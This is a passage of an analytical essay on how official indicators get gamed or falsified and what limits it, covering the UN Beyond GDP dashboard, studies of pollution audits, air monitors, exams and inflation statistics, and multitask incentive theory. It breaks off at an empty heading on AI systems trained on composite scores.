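The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard, a set of indicators published side by side, with 31 entries in four groups:

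- Peace, human rights and respect for the planet, with indicators such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.
- Current wellbeing, including household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and air pollution.
- Equity and inclusion, including income inequality, poverty and the pay gap between women and men.
- Sustainability and resilience, measured mostly by stocks such as buildings, natural resources and trust between people.

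The group limited the dashboard to outcomes to make it easier to interpret, leaving out research, state capacity and other things that help produce wellbeing. This should also make it harder to score well through activity that achieves nothing. But a few indicators are closer to means than ends, such as the share of rural people living within two kilometres of an all-season road, which a mayor could raise by building roads that hardly anyone uses.

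Keeping the indicators separate also limits how far gains in one can offset losses in another. The experts warn of a "sustainability mirage", in which growing wealth in machines and skills hides damage to nature. They therefore report environmental limits separately from the value of natural resources, so that new factories cannot make up for a collapsing ecosystem.

Much of the data is missing or late. Only 18 per cent of countries have figures on people's satisfaction with their last experience of public services, and 26 per cent on whether people feel safe walking after dark. Several indicators are published two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter. The data on life satisfaction comes from Gallup, a private company, and the group would like countries to run their own surveys instead. That would reduce dependence on one firm, but it would give governments control over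 the questions that Frey and Stutzer expected them to manipulate.

### Two headline numbers and no agreement

A dashboard does not show whether a country is better off overall when life expectancy rises and air quality falls. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that GDP's narrowness is part of its strength, because a single figure is easy to communicate and compare. People the group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. The group therefore wanted one or a few headline numbers to focus public debate and make governments more accountable.

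They considered two. The simpler one adjusts household disposable income for inequality, using the world median in some base year as the reference. The group left open which measure of inequality to use. One possible version uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything:

adjusted income = income × (1 − country's Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)

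With a reference Gini of 0.36, a country with an average income of $20,000 would score $21,875 if its Gini were 0.30 and $15,625 if it were 0.50. Most of the data already exist, but the measure would leave out health, safety and the environment.

The broader alternative starts from the same adjusted income and reduces it when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. As with Bhutan's thresholds, a country gets no bonus for exceeding the benchmark. But income has no upper limit, so it can still make up for a shortfall in any other area. If poor health cuts the score by 10 per cent, an 11 per cent rise in income restores it.

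The size of each deduction would depend on what people value. Economists have estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, but they lack comparable estimates for much of the rest. The HDI uses equal weights, which the experts considered transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Setting the weights with a statistical procedure only hides the value judgements, and asking experts or the public to set them makes the result depend on who takes part.

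After long discussions, the group agreed on neither number and suggested that a UN scientific committee continue the work. In the Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition*, outside researchers had urged the experts not to avoid an overall index just because people dispute its methods, and had recommended one in which strengths only partly offset weaknesses. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), economists affiliated with the UN, proposed their own headline measure in *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index*.

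The case for a headline number is strongest when its purpose is to compete with GDP for attention, and it weakens when money depends on the number. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP also wants international lenders to consider the new indicators when they allocate cheap loans and assess whether countries can carry their debts. Poor countries may well deserve more help than their GDP suggests, but this would give finance ministries a reason to care about figures that their own governments' statisticians produce. If lenders favour countries in greater need, a ministry might prefer some of those figures to look worse.

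### Where the negotiations stand

Governments have begun to try out the dashboard without waiting for a headline number. According to the United Nations (2026), Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. Britain tracks 59 measures of wellbeing and uses them to appraise public spending under Treasury guidance.

Member states remain divided over headline numbers. A September paper summarising more than 160 submissions reported that some want none, some want a few and others want a single composite index. It also suggested that the new measures could eventually be used in decisions about development finance. The talks resumed on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia, and a series of consultations is planned before negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

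## Pollution, exam and price data when outsiders do the measuring

If lenders start to allocate money by the new UN indicators, it will matter a great deal who produces the figures. Outsiders can alter figures too, as World Bank staff did with data about countries they did not work for. But in several other cases, the authorities changed who did the measuring, or how, and kept the goal much the same. These cases come close to isolating the effect of independent measurement.

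### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its high court ordered heavily polluting factories to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although taking and testing the samples properly could cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently took no readings.

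The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the readings were. Teams from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

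The legal limits and the penalties did not change. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had penalized about a tenth of these factories by cutting off their water or electricity.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, which provided an audit measure for both groups.

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to repeat visits | Gap |
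|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors had also placed 73 per cent of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

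Six months after the last audit, factories under the new rules were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than factories under the old rules. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, since those factories cleaned up most.

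Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't tell which ones produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The changes probably also depended on one another, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

Chinese mayors had targets for air quality as well as growth. Between 2006 and 2010 the central government gave cities up to 20 points for "blue-sky days", on which an index of air pollution stayed below 100:

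points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) ÷ 55%

A city got full marks if 85 per cent of its days met the pollution standard. Below that share, a day with a reading of 99 earned about a tenth of a point, while a day at 101 earned nothing. The cities reported the readings themselves.

In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. In about half of them, the readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) had a sudden break at the cut-off for a blue-sky day. As with the ceilings on accidental deaths, this points to false reports, because a mayor can gain a few blue-sky days by closing factories but can't control the air precisely enough to cause a break at the cut-off. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted, showed no break.

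Suspicious readings were also more common on clear days with little wind, when residents had less reason to doubt them. Ghanem and Zhang still called their evidence suggestive, because they had no independent measurements for most cities.

Automatic reporting later provided a stronger test. Between late 2012 and early 2014, cities connected their monitors to a national system that sent readings to the central government in real time. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, but the figures no longer passed through the city's environmental bureau first. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 monitoring stations just before and just after the switch. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average level afterwards, while satellite measurements of haze did not change.

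Cities could switch to automatic monitors before their deadline, so some might have chosen a clean season to disguise the jump in reported pollution. But the jump was even larger among cities that switched exactly on the deadline. City-by-city tests showed clear signs of under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities with good enough data. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. Readings did not bunch at the official cut-offs once the monitors were automatic.

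The false readings had probably harmed people who relied on them. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by nearly a fifth. Some of the increase may have come from publicity about the new system rather than from its readings. Either way, many residents had not known enough to protect themselves.

Better measurement also seems to have made the air cleaner. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that the monitors led officials to punish more polluting firms and reduced overall pollution, especially where officials had little scope to manipulate the data. But officials diverted some of their effort to the areas around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution near the automatic monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared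 with areas farther away. This diversion can still make sense if the monitors are where most people live.

### Contracts for the monitors

Automation made it harder to falsify the reports, so some officials interfered with the air going into the instruments, and others sprayed water near them. In October 2016, police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the detectors. That December, China's highest court and prosecutors made such tampering a crime, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

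By then the central government had taken over the stations from the cities. From 2016, six private firms ran them under contracts that the environment ministry awarded and paid for. This looks much like the arrangement in Gujarat, since the cities could neither choose their monitor nor pay it for monitoring. But they could still buy other things from the firm that monitored them.

Many cities gave contracts to the firms that monitored them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied pairs of cities and firms that did business at least once between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave its own monitor a contract in any quarter rose by about 17 percentage points relative to its chance of hiring the other five firms. The typical chance before the reform was about 12 per cent. The contracts were mostly for extra monitoring stations in industrial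 zones and outlying areas, so each one may have looked ordinary.

After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its national stations fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while satellite estimates stayed the same. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the next round of promotions, and so still eligible. Factories within 15 kilometres of a station also received fewer air pollution penalties, relative to factories farther away.

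The cities that signed these contracts were not a random sample, and they may have been rewarding firms that had already been lenient. But reported pollution did not start to fall before the contract, as it should have if that were the case. The satellite estimates are rough, but the timing, the officials' ages and the drop in penalties all support the same explanation. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for factories and auditors to find a similar way around the rules.

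### Clean air every sixth day

In the United States, accurate pollution monitors gave a slightly misleading average because anyone could find out when they would be running. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many stations measure particles only one day in six, and it published the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

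Around these stations, the air was 1.6 per cent dirtier on days without monitoring. An average based only on monitored days would therefore be too low by

1.6% × 5 ÷ 6 = 1.3%

That is small, but the gap exceeded 7 per cent after a month in which a county's pollution had been above the annual standard. It was close to zero when pollution had been far below. The standard matters to counties because those that break it face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads.

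There was no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a station closed. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for both facts. Local governments seem to have helped arrange the cleaner days. On days when the monitors were on, they were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. These warnings can explain only part of the gap, because the schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined.

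This could happen without anyone falsifying a reading, because the air was cleaner on monitored days. Pollution does not seem to have been higher than usual on the other days, so residents gained a little clean air, but the regulator overestimated air quality for the year as a whole. Measuring every day would have cost about $20,000 more per station per year, or roughly $12 million for the 600 or so stations. Measuring one day in three might have been enough, since Zou found hardly any gap at stations on that schedule.

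Some local agencies may also have selected which days to measure by switching monitors off when pollution was high. Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American monitors for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. They found that one in Jersey City sampled a third less often on days with pollution alerts, and that 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

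### Exams without answer sheets

Indonesia changed how pupils sat a national exam without changing what it tested. Pupils take these exams at about 15, and the results largely decide which senior secondary school they can attend. Local governments also see good results as prestigious. When the exam was on paper, cheating was easy. Pupils bought answer keys or got them from teachers, and some teachers corrected the answer sheets before sending them off. In 2015 the education ministry checked for suspicious patterns of answers, much as Jacob and Levitt had done in Chicago, and flagged a third of schools.

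The ministry told district governments the results but punished no one, and the patterns were much the same a year later. It had already tried handing out 20 versions of the exam paper in each room. It then moved the exams onto computers, which drew each pupil's questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject and sent the answers straight to the ministry. By 2019, 78 per cent of junior secondary schools had switched.

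Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, estimate that a school's average score fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation, in its first year of using computers for the exam. The fall was about the same in schools with and without a computer lab, which suggests that pupils' unfamiliarity with computers does not explain it, and it was steeper in schools that the ministry had flagged. The new scores also separated strong and weak pupils better, as universities and employers need them to.

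Schools that still used paper exams also became more honest when many nearby schools had switched to computers. When the share of a district's schools using computers rose by ten percentage points, the ministry's honesty score for the remaining schools rose by about one point out of 100. This may be because cheating is easier to justify when everyone nearby is doing it.

It is less clear that pupils learned more. An earlier draft, *From Cheating to Learning?*, reported that scores recovered within two years, which might have meant that teachers had started to teach instead of cheat. The 2024 version allows for the effect on neighbouring schools and finds no improvement within three years. Indonesia abolished the exams in 2020, so nobody can follow the schools for longer. The outcome may have differed from Gujarat's because a factory with a bad reading could lose its electricity, while a school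 with a low score lost mainly prestige. Cleaning waste water is also probably easier than improving a whole school's teaching.

Computer-based testing did not permanently end cheating. The Jakarta Post's *Organized cheating mars state university entrance exam* (2025) reports organised cheating in a different computer-based exam and quotes an official who said new technology had made the methods harder to detect.

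### Argentina's two inflation rates

In these cases a central authority wanted accurate data from the people below it, but in Argentina the national government itself wanted a lower inflation figure. Inflation was rising in the mid-2000s, and officials tried to find out which shops the statistics office visited for its consumer price index. In early 2007 the government replaced the head of the team that produced the index. Reported inflation then stayed low while households kept seeing steep price rises. The low figure also saved the government money, because payments on much of its debt rose with the official index.

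Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist working in the United States, collected prices every day from supermarkets' websites, which the government could not easily alter. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) puts average inflation between 2007 and 2011 at 20.1 per cent a year using online prices and 8.5 per cent in the official index. Over three and a half years, prices would rise by about 90 per cent at the online rate and 33 per cent at the official rate.

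Cavallo's *Online and official price indexes* applied the same method to Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, using the largest supermarket in each, and the online index stayed close to official inflation in all four. This makes it less likely that the gap in Argentina arose because supermarket websites don't cover the whole economy and food prices rose faster than rent or bus fares. The website Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), where the Argentine results appeared, also used the statistics office's own pre-2007 methods, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap.

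Like the household surveys that exposed exaggerated vaccination figures, the online index showed that the official number was wrong but could not correct it. Economists inside Argentina risked fines if they published their own estimates, so opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began to publish an average of these estimates instead. The official index became credible again only after a new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistics office.

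### What protects the measurer

When a government dismisses a statistician over an unwelcome figure, the successor has a personal stake in what that figure shows. On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the agency had reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs in total. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence.

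Large revisions are normal in these data. The first estimate comes out before many employers have replied to the survey, and the agency corrects it as more answers arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, defended McEntarfer. He explained that the commissioner does not produce the numbers and sees them only after staff have finished.

In September 2025 the agency reported very weak hiring in August and revised June to a loss of 13,000 jobs, the first monthly fall since 2020, although critics had feared that it would now produce figures more pleasing to the president. The bad figures are good evidence that nobody was falsifying the reports at that point, but they can't show how staff would respond to years of pressure. As a replacement, Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, a critic of the agency from a conservative think tank, but the White House withdrew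 the nomination within two months. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the agency.

American statistics did get worse in 2025, but for more mundane reasons. Before the dismissal, the agency had already stopped collecting consumer prices in some cities because it was short of staff. A government shutdown that autumn left the country without an unemployment rate for October. Missing data are a smaller problem than false data because everyone can see the gap, but a government can weaken an awkward statistic by underfunding it as well as by interfering with it.

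The commissioner's legal protection is weak, as the dismissal showed. The figures are better protected, because many people work on them and the agency checks them against other records. Employers pay state unemployment insurance tax for nearly every worker, and each year the agency corrects its job totals to match the tax records. The correction for March 2025 removed about 900,000 jobs. Anyone who wanted to keep inflating the monthly figures would have to corrupt the tax records too, or explain a growing gap between the two.

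In late 2024, a constitutional reform in Mexico abolished several autonomous bodies, including the National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL). CONEVAL, which had academics on its governing board, had independently calculated the country's poverty rate and assessed its social programmes. The national statistics office, INEGI, took over the poverty figures in July 2025. A month later it announced that poverty had fallen from 36.3 per cent in 2022 to 29.6 per cent in 2024.

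The evidence for manipulation is weak, although the timing looks suspicious. INEGI had always run the household survey behind the figures, and it had finished the 2024 round before CONEVAL closed. It applied CONEVAL's method and released the data, so outsiders could repeat the calculation. The minimum wage had also risen steeply, which makes a large fall in poverty plausible. INEGI is autonomous under the constitution, unlike Argentina's statistics office in 2007.

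Mexico no longer has a second institution with the standing to object. For its 2015 survey, INEGI changed how its interviewers checked people's answers about income, and the incomes of the poorest households appeared to rise sharply. When INEGI published the results in July 2016, CONEVAL complained publicly that the new figures were not comparable with the old ones and held back its poverty estimates. INEGI now measures poverty itself, so if it changes its procedures again, it will be judging its own survey. The next survey in the two-yearly series is for 2026, with poverty figures normally due in 2027.

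## Which features of an indicator limited distortion

Independent measurement makes false figures harder to report, but it does not prevent a mayor from neglecting clinics to build a road and then truthfully reporting the road. In the early 1990s, economists developed a theory of how targets divert effort towards what is measured. It shows when a target for part of what matters is better than no target, and what else a government then needs to measure. It also helps in judging the other features that reformers recommend, most of which are supported by less evidence than independent measurement is.

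### An official with two jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. One of their examples was the American argument over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach only what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both can happen at once, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

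Suppose an official divides effort between roads (x) and clinics (y), and

welfare = √x + √y

Because of the square roots, the first bit of effort on either task does the most good. On a fixed salary, the official takes enough pride in the job to spend 2 units of effort on each task. The government then offers a bonus for roads, which are easy to measure. The official works much harder, but only on roads.

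| Arrangement | Effort on roads | Effort on clinics | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Bonus for roads | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Bonus for roads, with a floor of 3 for clinics | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Ten units split evenly | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

Even this crude target is better than none, because total effort rises from 4 units to 10. When all x units of effort go into roads, welfare is √x, which exceeds the 2.83 reached without a target only if x exceeds 8. The bonus therefore has to more than double the official's total effort to raise welfare, and a weaker response would do harm.

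The floor recovers about 93 per cent of the welfare that the lopsided effort loses. Moving 3 units from roads to clinics reduces welfare from roads by 0.52 and increases welfare from clinics by 1.73. The government can set the level imprecisely, since even a floor of 1 would raise welfare to 4, but it has to measure clinics well enough to know whether the official has reached the floor.

Crude targets do much worse when people need both things. If welfare is √x × √y, the fixed salary yields 2 and the bonus for roads yields nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that whenever the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to the measured result. Their example was a builder remodelling a house. The owner could pay extra for finishing on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, so the bonus might lead to careless work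 finished on schedule.

That proof assumes that an hour on one task costs the worker exactly as much as an hour on the other. Any bonus, however small, then pulls all the effort towards the measured task. A token bonus would be the worst choice of all in the example, because it would move the official's 4 units to roads without adding any, and welfare would fall to 2. Real officials are probably less single-minded. For tasks that compete only partly, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula that in words is

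best bonus per unit of x = (value of a unit of x − value of the y it displaces) ÷ (1 + allowance for risk)

The allowance compensates cautious workers for the unpredictable pay that a noisy measure causes. Suppose an extra unit of basic skills is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of creative thinking, which is worth 12 per unit. Ignoring the allowance, the best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4. If the extra unit of basic skills displaces a whole unit of creative thinking, the result is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school should pay no bonus for basic skills even if it can measure them perfectly.

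*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies pay based on a measure other than the employer's real goal. Such pay generally fails to produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who does not mind risk. How well it works depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the goal, which a correlation between the two does not establish. GDP and welfare have a correlation of 0.98 across countries, but we cannot use that figure to judge the value of one more bridge built by a mayor who wants a promotion.

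An employer who can't measure a task can still protect it by weakening the rewards for other tasks that compete for the worker's time. The employer can also split the job, so that one teacher earns a bonus for basic skills and another teaches writing on a fixed salary. Splitting the job would be difficult for mayors, who need to weigh roads against clinics themselves.

### Clean-air floors in China

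China has tried something close to a bonus with a floor. Its city leaders still gain from fast growth, but their cities must also have a minimum number of days a year with an air quality index of 100 or lower (lower is cleaner). Leaders gain nothing by exceeding the minimum, but if they miss it, the city risks public criticism and they may lose their chance of promotion.

Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, followed 311 cities from 2015 to 2019. The cities met their minimum number of clean days in 58 per cent of the cases with data. In each case, the researchers found the date on which the outcome became certain. Suppose the minimum is 250 and a city has had 249 clean days by day 314. If day 315 is clean, the city meets its minimum with 50 days left in the year. If the city has had only 199 clean days by day 314 and day 315 is polluted, it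 will miss the minimum even if the remaining 50 days are all clean. The researchers then compared air quality just before and just after these dates, allowing for weather and season.

Once a city had met its minimum, the index worsened by 4.8 points, or about 6 per cent of its average level. It worsened by 7.8 points in cities whose growth in the previous quarter had been below their province's median, and by only 1.5 points in the others, a change that chance could easily explain. Factories' sulphur dioxide emissions also rose once the minimum had been met. Officials had evidently been restricting factories and stopped when it no longer helped them.

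The official in the example would behave this way, doing what the floor requires and putting the rest of their effort into growth. Cao and colleagues do not regard this as gaming, because the government had asked only for a minimum. If residents deserve cleaner air than that, the remedy is to raise the floor.

Weather may explain part of the results. A city can only reach its minimum on a clean day, and clean days tend to come in spells, so the air would often get worse afterwards whatever officials did. The researchers left out the two days around each date, but this may not remove the whole effect. Weather would not explain, however, why the slackening was concentrated in cities with slow growth. The readings may also have slightly understated pollution, because Fisman and colleagues found that some cities in these years won over the firms running their monitors. The researchers checked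 for an unusual cluster of readings just below 100 and found none, but a monitor that reads a few per cent low every day would not produce one.

The study also can't show how much cleaner the floors made the air over a whole year, because it compares days within a city rather than cities with and without floors. The study is good evidence that a floor changes what officials do, but only until they reach it.

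An earlier version, *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, reports that the slackening came mainly from leaders who had arrived from elsewhere. Leaders promoted from within the city hardly reduced their efforts, perhaps because they cared more about the place. Officials also slackened less in cities that the environment ministry watched closely, with a monthly list of the ten worst.

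A floor can also shift the damage to something it doesn't cover. *Land use supervision and environmental pollution* examines new Chinese bureaus that reduced illegal land use. Officials still had to meet growth targets with less industrial land, so they relaxed environmental rules, and pollution rose. The effect was strongest where officials had the most to gain from promotion.

### How the features compare

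The table's ratings of each feature are based on cases in which someone had a reason to distort the indicator. Features marked "untested" may look robust only because nobody had such a reason.

| Feature | Supporting case | Contrary case | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent collection | Factory auditors in Gujarat | Chinese cities that gave contracts to their air monitors | Strong against falsification, weak against diversion |
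| Coverage of what officials can sacrifice | Bristol's cancelled eye appointments, which had no target | English hospitals overall, where less monitored care did not measurably suffer | Moderate |
| Floors | Clean-air days in China | Ceilings on accidental deaths in China | Moderate if outsiders measure, weak if officials report |
| Averages that reward balance | Human Development Index since 2010 | None | Untested |
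| Smooth rewards instead of pass marks | Chinese cities that kept cleaning up after certain failure | GAVI's $20 per vaccinated child | Moderate against bunching, weak against exaggeration |
| Unpredictable content | Texas fourth-graders, whose inflated scores came from familiar questions | Texas eighth-graders, whose inflated scores did not | Moderate for content, untested for weights |
| Low stakes | Human Development Index, Bhutan's happiness index | Commercial school tests of the 1980s | Untested for the indices, moderate for audit measures |
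| Regular revision | None that isolates it | Doing Business, where a manager timed a change of method | Weak |

### Honest figures and complete ones

Independent data collection is the feature best supported by evidence, including a randomised experiment, but it addresses only false reporting. The official with a bonus for roads reports truthfully, so even a perfect auditor would leave welfare at 3.16.

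Auditing can still improve what officials do. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can treat falsifying the accounts as one more task, which raises the measure without helping the employer. If an auditor makes that task riskier, employees will shift some of their effort to other tasks, which may well be useful. This seems to have happened in the Chinese counties where officials could no longer safely report false growth.

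Coverage deals with diversion directly. An indicator should include whatever people can most easily give up to raise the number, even though it cannot include everything that matters. One way to find those things in advance is what *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) calls "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how they would exploit a proposed metric and then close the gaps. Bristol's managers could probably have told the government that follow-up appointments were at risk before it set a target for new patients.

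Even a poor measure of a neglected goal can help. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and sport don't count towards it. Manheim suggests that just recording hours of art would reduce the temptation to cancel it. But extra measures add little if they share a weakness. Testing more subjects takes up lesson time, and it won't help if teachers change pupils' answers. The 41 measures in Doing Business came largely from the same small groups of local experts.

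The evidence that coverage matters comes mostly from cases where it was missing and harm followed. English hospitals don't fit the theory well, because the care that the government watched less closely did not get measurably worse on average. Doctors and nurses may have kept doing unrewarded work because they cared about it, as the official on a fixed salary did. That motivation helps where workers have it, but a government can't assume that they all do.

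### Floors, balanced averages and pass marks

If the government can measure both roads and clinics well, it has an alternative to a floor. Suppose it pays the official according to an average of the two. Under an arithmetic mean, any split of 10 units scores 5, so the official can do whichever task is easier. Under a geometric mean, the even split still scores 5, but 9 units on roads and 1 on clinics score only

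√(9 × 1) = 3

An official paid this way would choose the even split, which is slightly better than the floor. In theory, the Human Development Index has a better formula than it used to, but nobody has tested how officials would behave under it. A geometric mean also requires accurate figures for every component at every level, while a floor only requires checking whether the official has reached it.

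Floors fail when officials report their own results. China's ceilings on accidental deaths were the same kind of threshold as a floor, and reported deaths clustered just below them. Officials also tend to treat a limit as the amount expected of them. Manheim gives the example of airlines. Once a rule capped crews' hours, airlines had to record those hours, and they then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A regulator should set a floor at a level it would find acceptable if everyone only just reached it.

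How much a pass mark distorts behaviour depends largely on how the authorities treat results on either side of it. In the cities Cao and colleagues studied, the air improved by 4.8 points once failure was certain. Under a simple pass mark, leaders would have had little reason to keep trying at that stage, but the authorities punished large misses more than small ones. Compared with cities that met the minimum, the chance of a public rebuke or a summons from the ministry was 7 percentage points higher after a moderate miss and 12 points higher after a severe one. Each further clean day therefore still helped the leader of a failing city. Some of the improvement may also have occurred because polluted spells end by themselves.

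A school rating that gave credit for every pupil's progress would likewise remove schools' reason to favour pupils near the pass mark, but not their reason to exaggerate results. GAVI's payments had no threshold, and governments still reported far more vaccinations than surveys found. Removing a threshold also makes cheating harder to detect, because false figures no longer cluster on one side of it and an investigator needs a second measure to find them.

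### Keeping people guessing

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended not telling civil service candidates which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. Bevan and Hood later suggested more randomness in judging English hospitals for the same reason. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer worked out when this unpredictability should help.

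In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. Suppose the worker is an official, and the government pays 2 for each unit of effort on either roads or clinics. Ten units earn 20 however the official divides them, so the official does only the easier task. Now suppose the government instead commits to tossing a coin at the end of the year to decide which task pays 3 per unit and which pays 1.

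| Effort | If roads pay more | If clinics pay more |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 units on roads | 30 | 10 |
| 5 units on each | 20 | 20 |

The average is 20 either way, but the even split guarantees it. A cautious official will choose a nearly even split unless one task is much easier than the other. The drawback is that such an official will want higher pay for bearing any remaining risk.

Ederer and colleagues prove that the benefit of keeping the weights secret does not outweigh this drawback if the employer already knows which task is easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer has no particular need for a balance between the tasks. At least one of these conditions holds in many cases. For example, a large organisation that can absorb a bad year may take the risk of concentrating on the easier task. Choosing at random between formulas for roads and clinics also gives no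 incentive to improve schools if neither formula counts them.

The paper contains no test on real people, and none of the cases in earlier sections involved random weights. Its example of what happens without secrecy is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine U.S. News, which published its weights. Law schools cut their full-time intake to raise the typical entrance score, and created makeshift jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate. Uncertain weights would have made these tricks less rewarding, but the figures would have been just as misleading.

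There is better evidence that an indicator is distorted less when people can't predict what it will measure. The Texas tests covered only part of what a child should know, and the American air monitors sampled only part of the year's air. In both cases people could find out in advance which part would be measured.

Manheim warns, however, that people gradually infer what an organisation is measuring from who gets rewarded, so a secret works best when the measurer uses it once and then replaces it, as examiners do with questions. Someone who picks the secret weights after seeing the results can also favour friends, which would have helped the World Bank staff who were looking for a way to raise China's rank. A public lottery with rules fixed in advance avoids this.

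### Low stakes and regular revision

The simplest way to limit distortion of an indicator is to attach only small rewards or penalties to it. Campbell expected distortion to grow with pressure, and the cases mostly fit this, since cheating in Chicago responded even to modest incentives. But lowering the stakes also loses the benefits of a target. English patients got shorter waits, and some Texas pupils earned more as adults, because someone's job or reputation was at risk.

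We can learn little about design from life expectancy, the Human Development Index and Bhutan's happiness index. They have good reputations and have escaped serious scandal, but officials have had little to gain from raising them. An indicator deserves more credit if it stayed accurate while someone powerful wanted a different answer. China's growth figures between 2002 and 2008 are one example. The American jobs figures after August 2025 are another, though they have been under pressure for only a short time.

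Low stakes may not last, either. Britain developed a short phonics check to find six-year-olds at risk of falling behind in reading, but according to Manheim, it soon became a way of judging their teachers and schools. Designers of any diagnostic measure should therefore ask whether it would still work if it became a target.

That is one reason to review indicators regularly. Manheim recommends setting a review date in advance and naming events that would trigger an earlier review, such as customer satisfaction falling while sales rise. New data sources have a temporary advantage because people have not yet learned to exploit them. This advice is sensible, but hardly anyone has tested it, and the advantage of new data might last for years or only a few months.

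Revising an indicator also has drawbacks. The change of method at Doing Business gave a manager an opportunity to lower Azerbaijan's score. Revisions make it harder to compare a target with its audit measure over time. A government can reduce this problem by revising the target and leaving the audit measure unchanged.

After a review, the government should sometimes keep measuring the indicator but stop rewarding officials for it. Manheim suggests that an organisation can use the figures to see who is doing well and ask those people to help colleagues who are struggling, instead of using them to decide bonuses. Dropping the bonus also loses the extra effort it can produce. In the example of roads and clinics, dropping it would be the right choice whenever the bonus failed to double the official's effort and the government could not enforce a floor.

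## AI systems trained on composite scores

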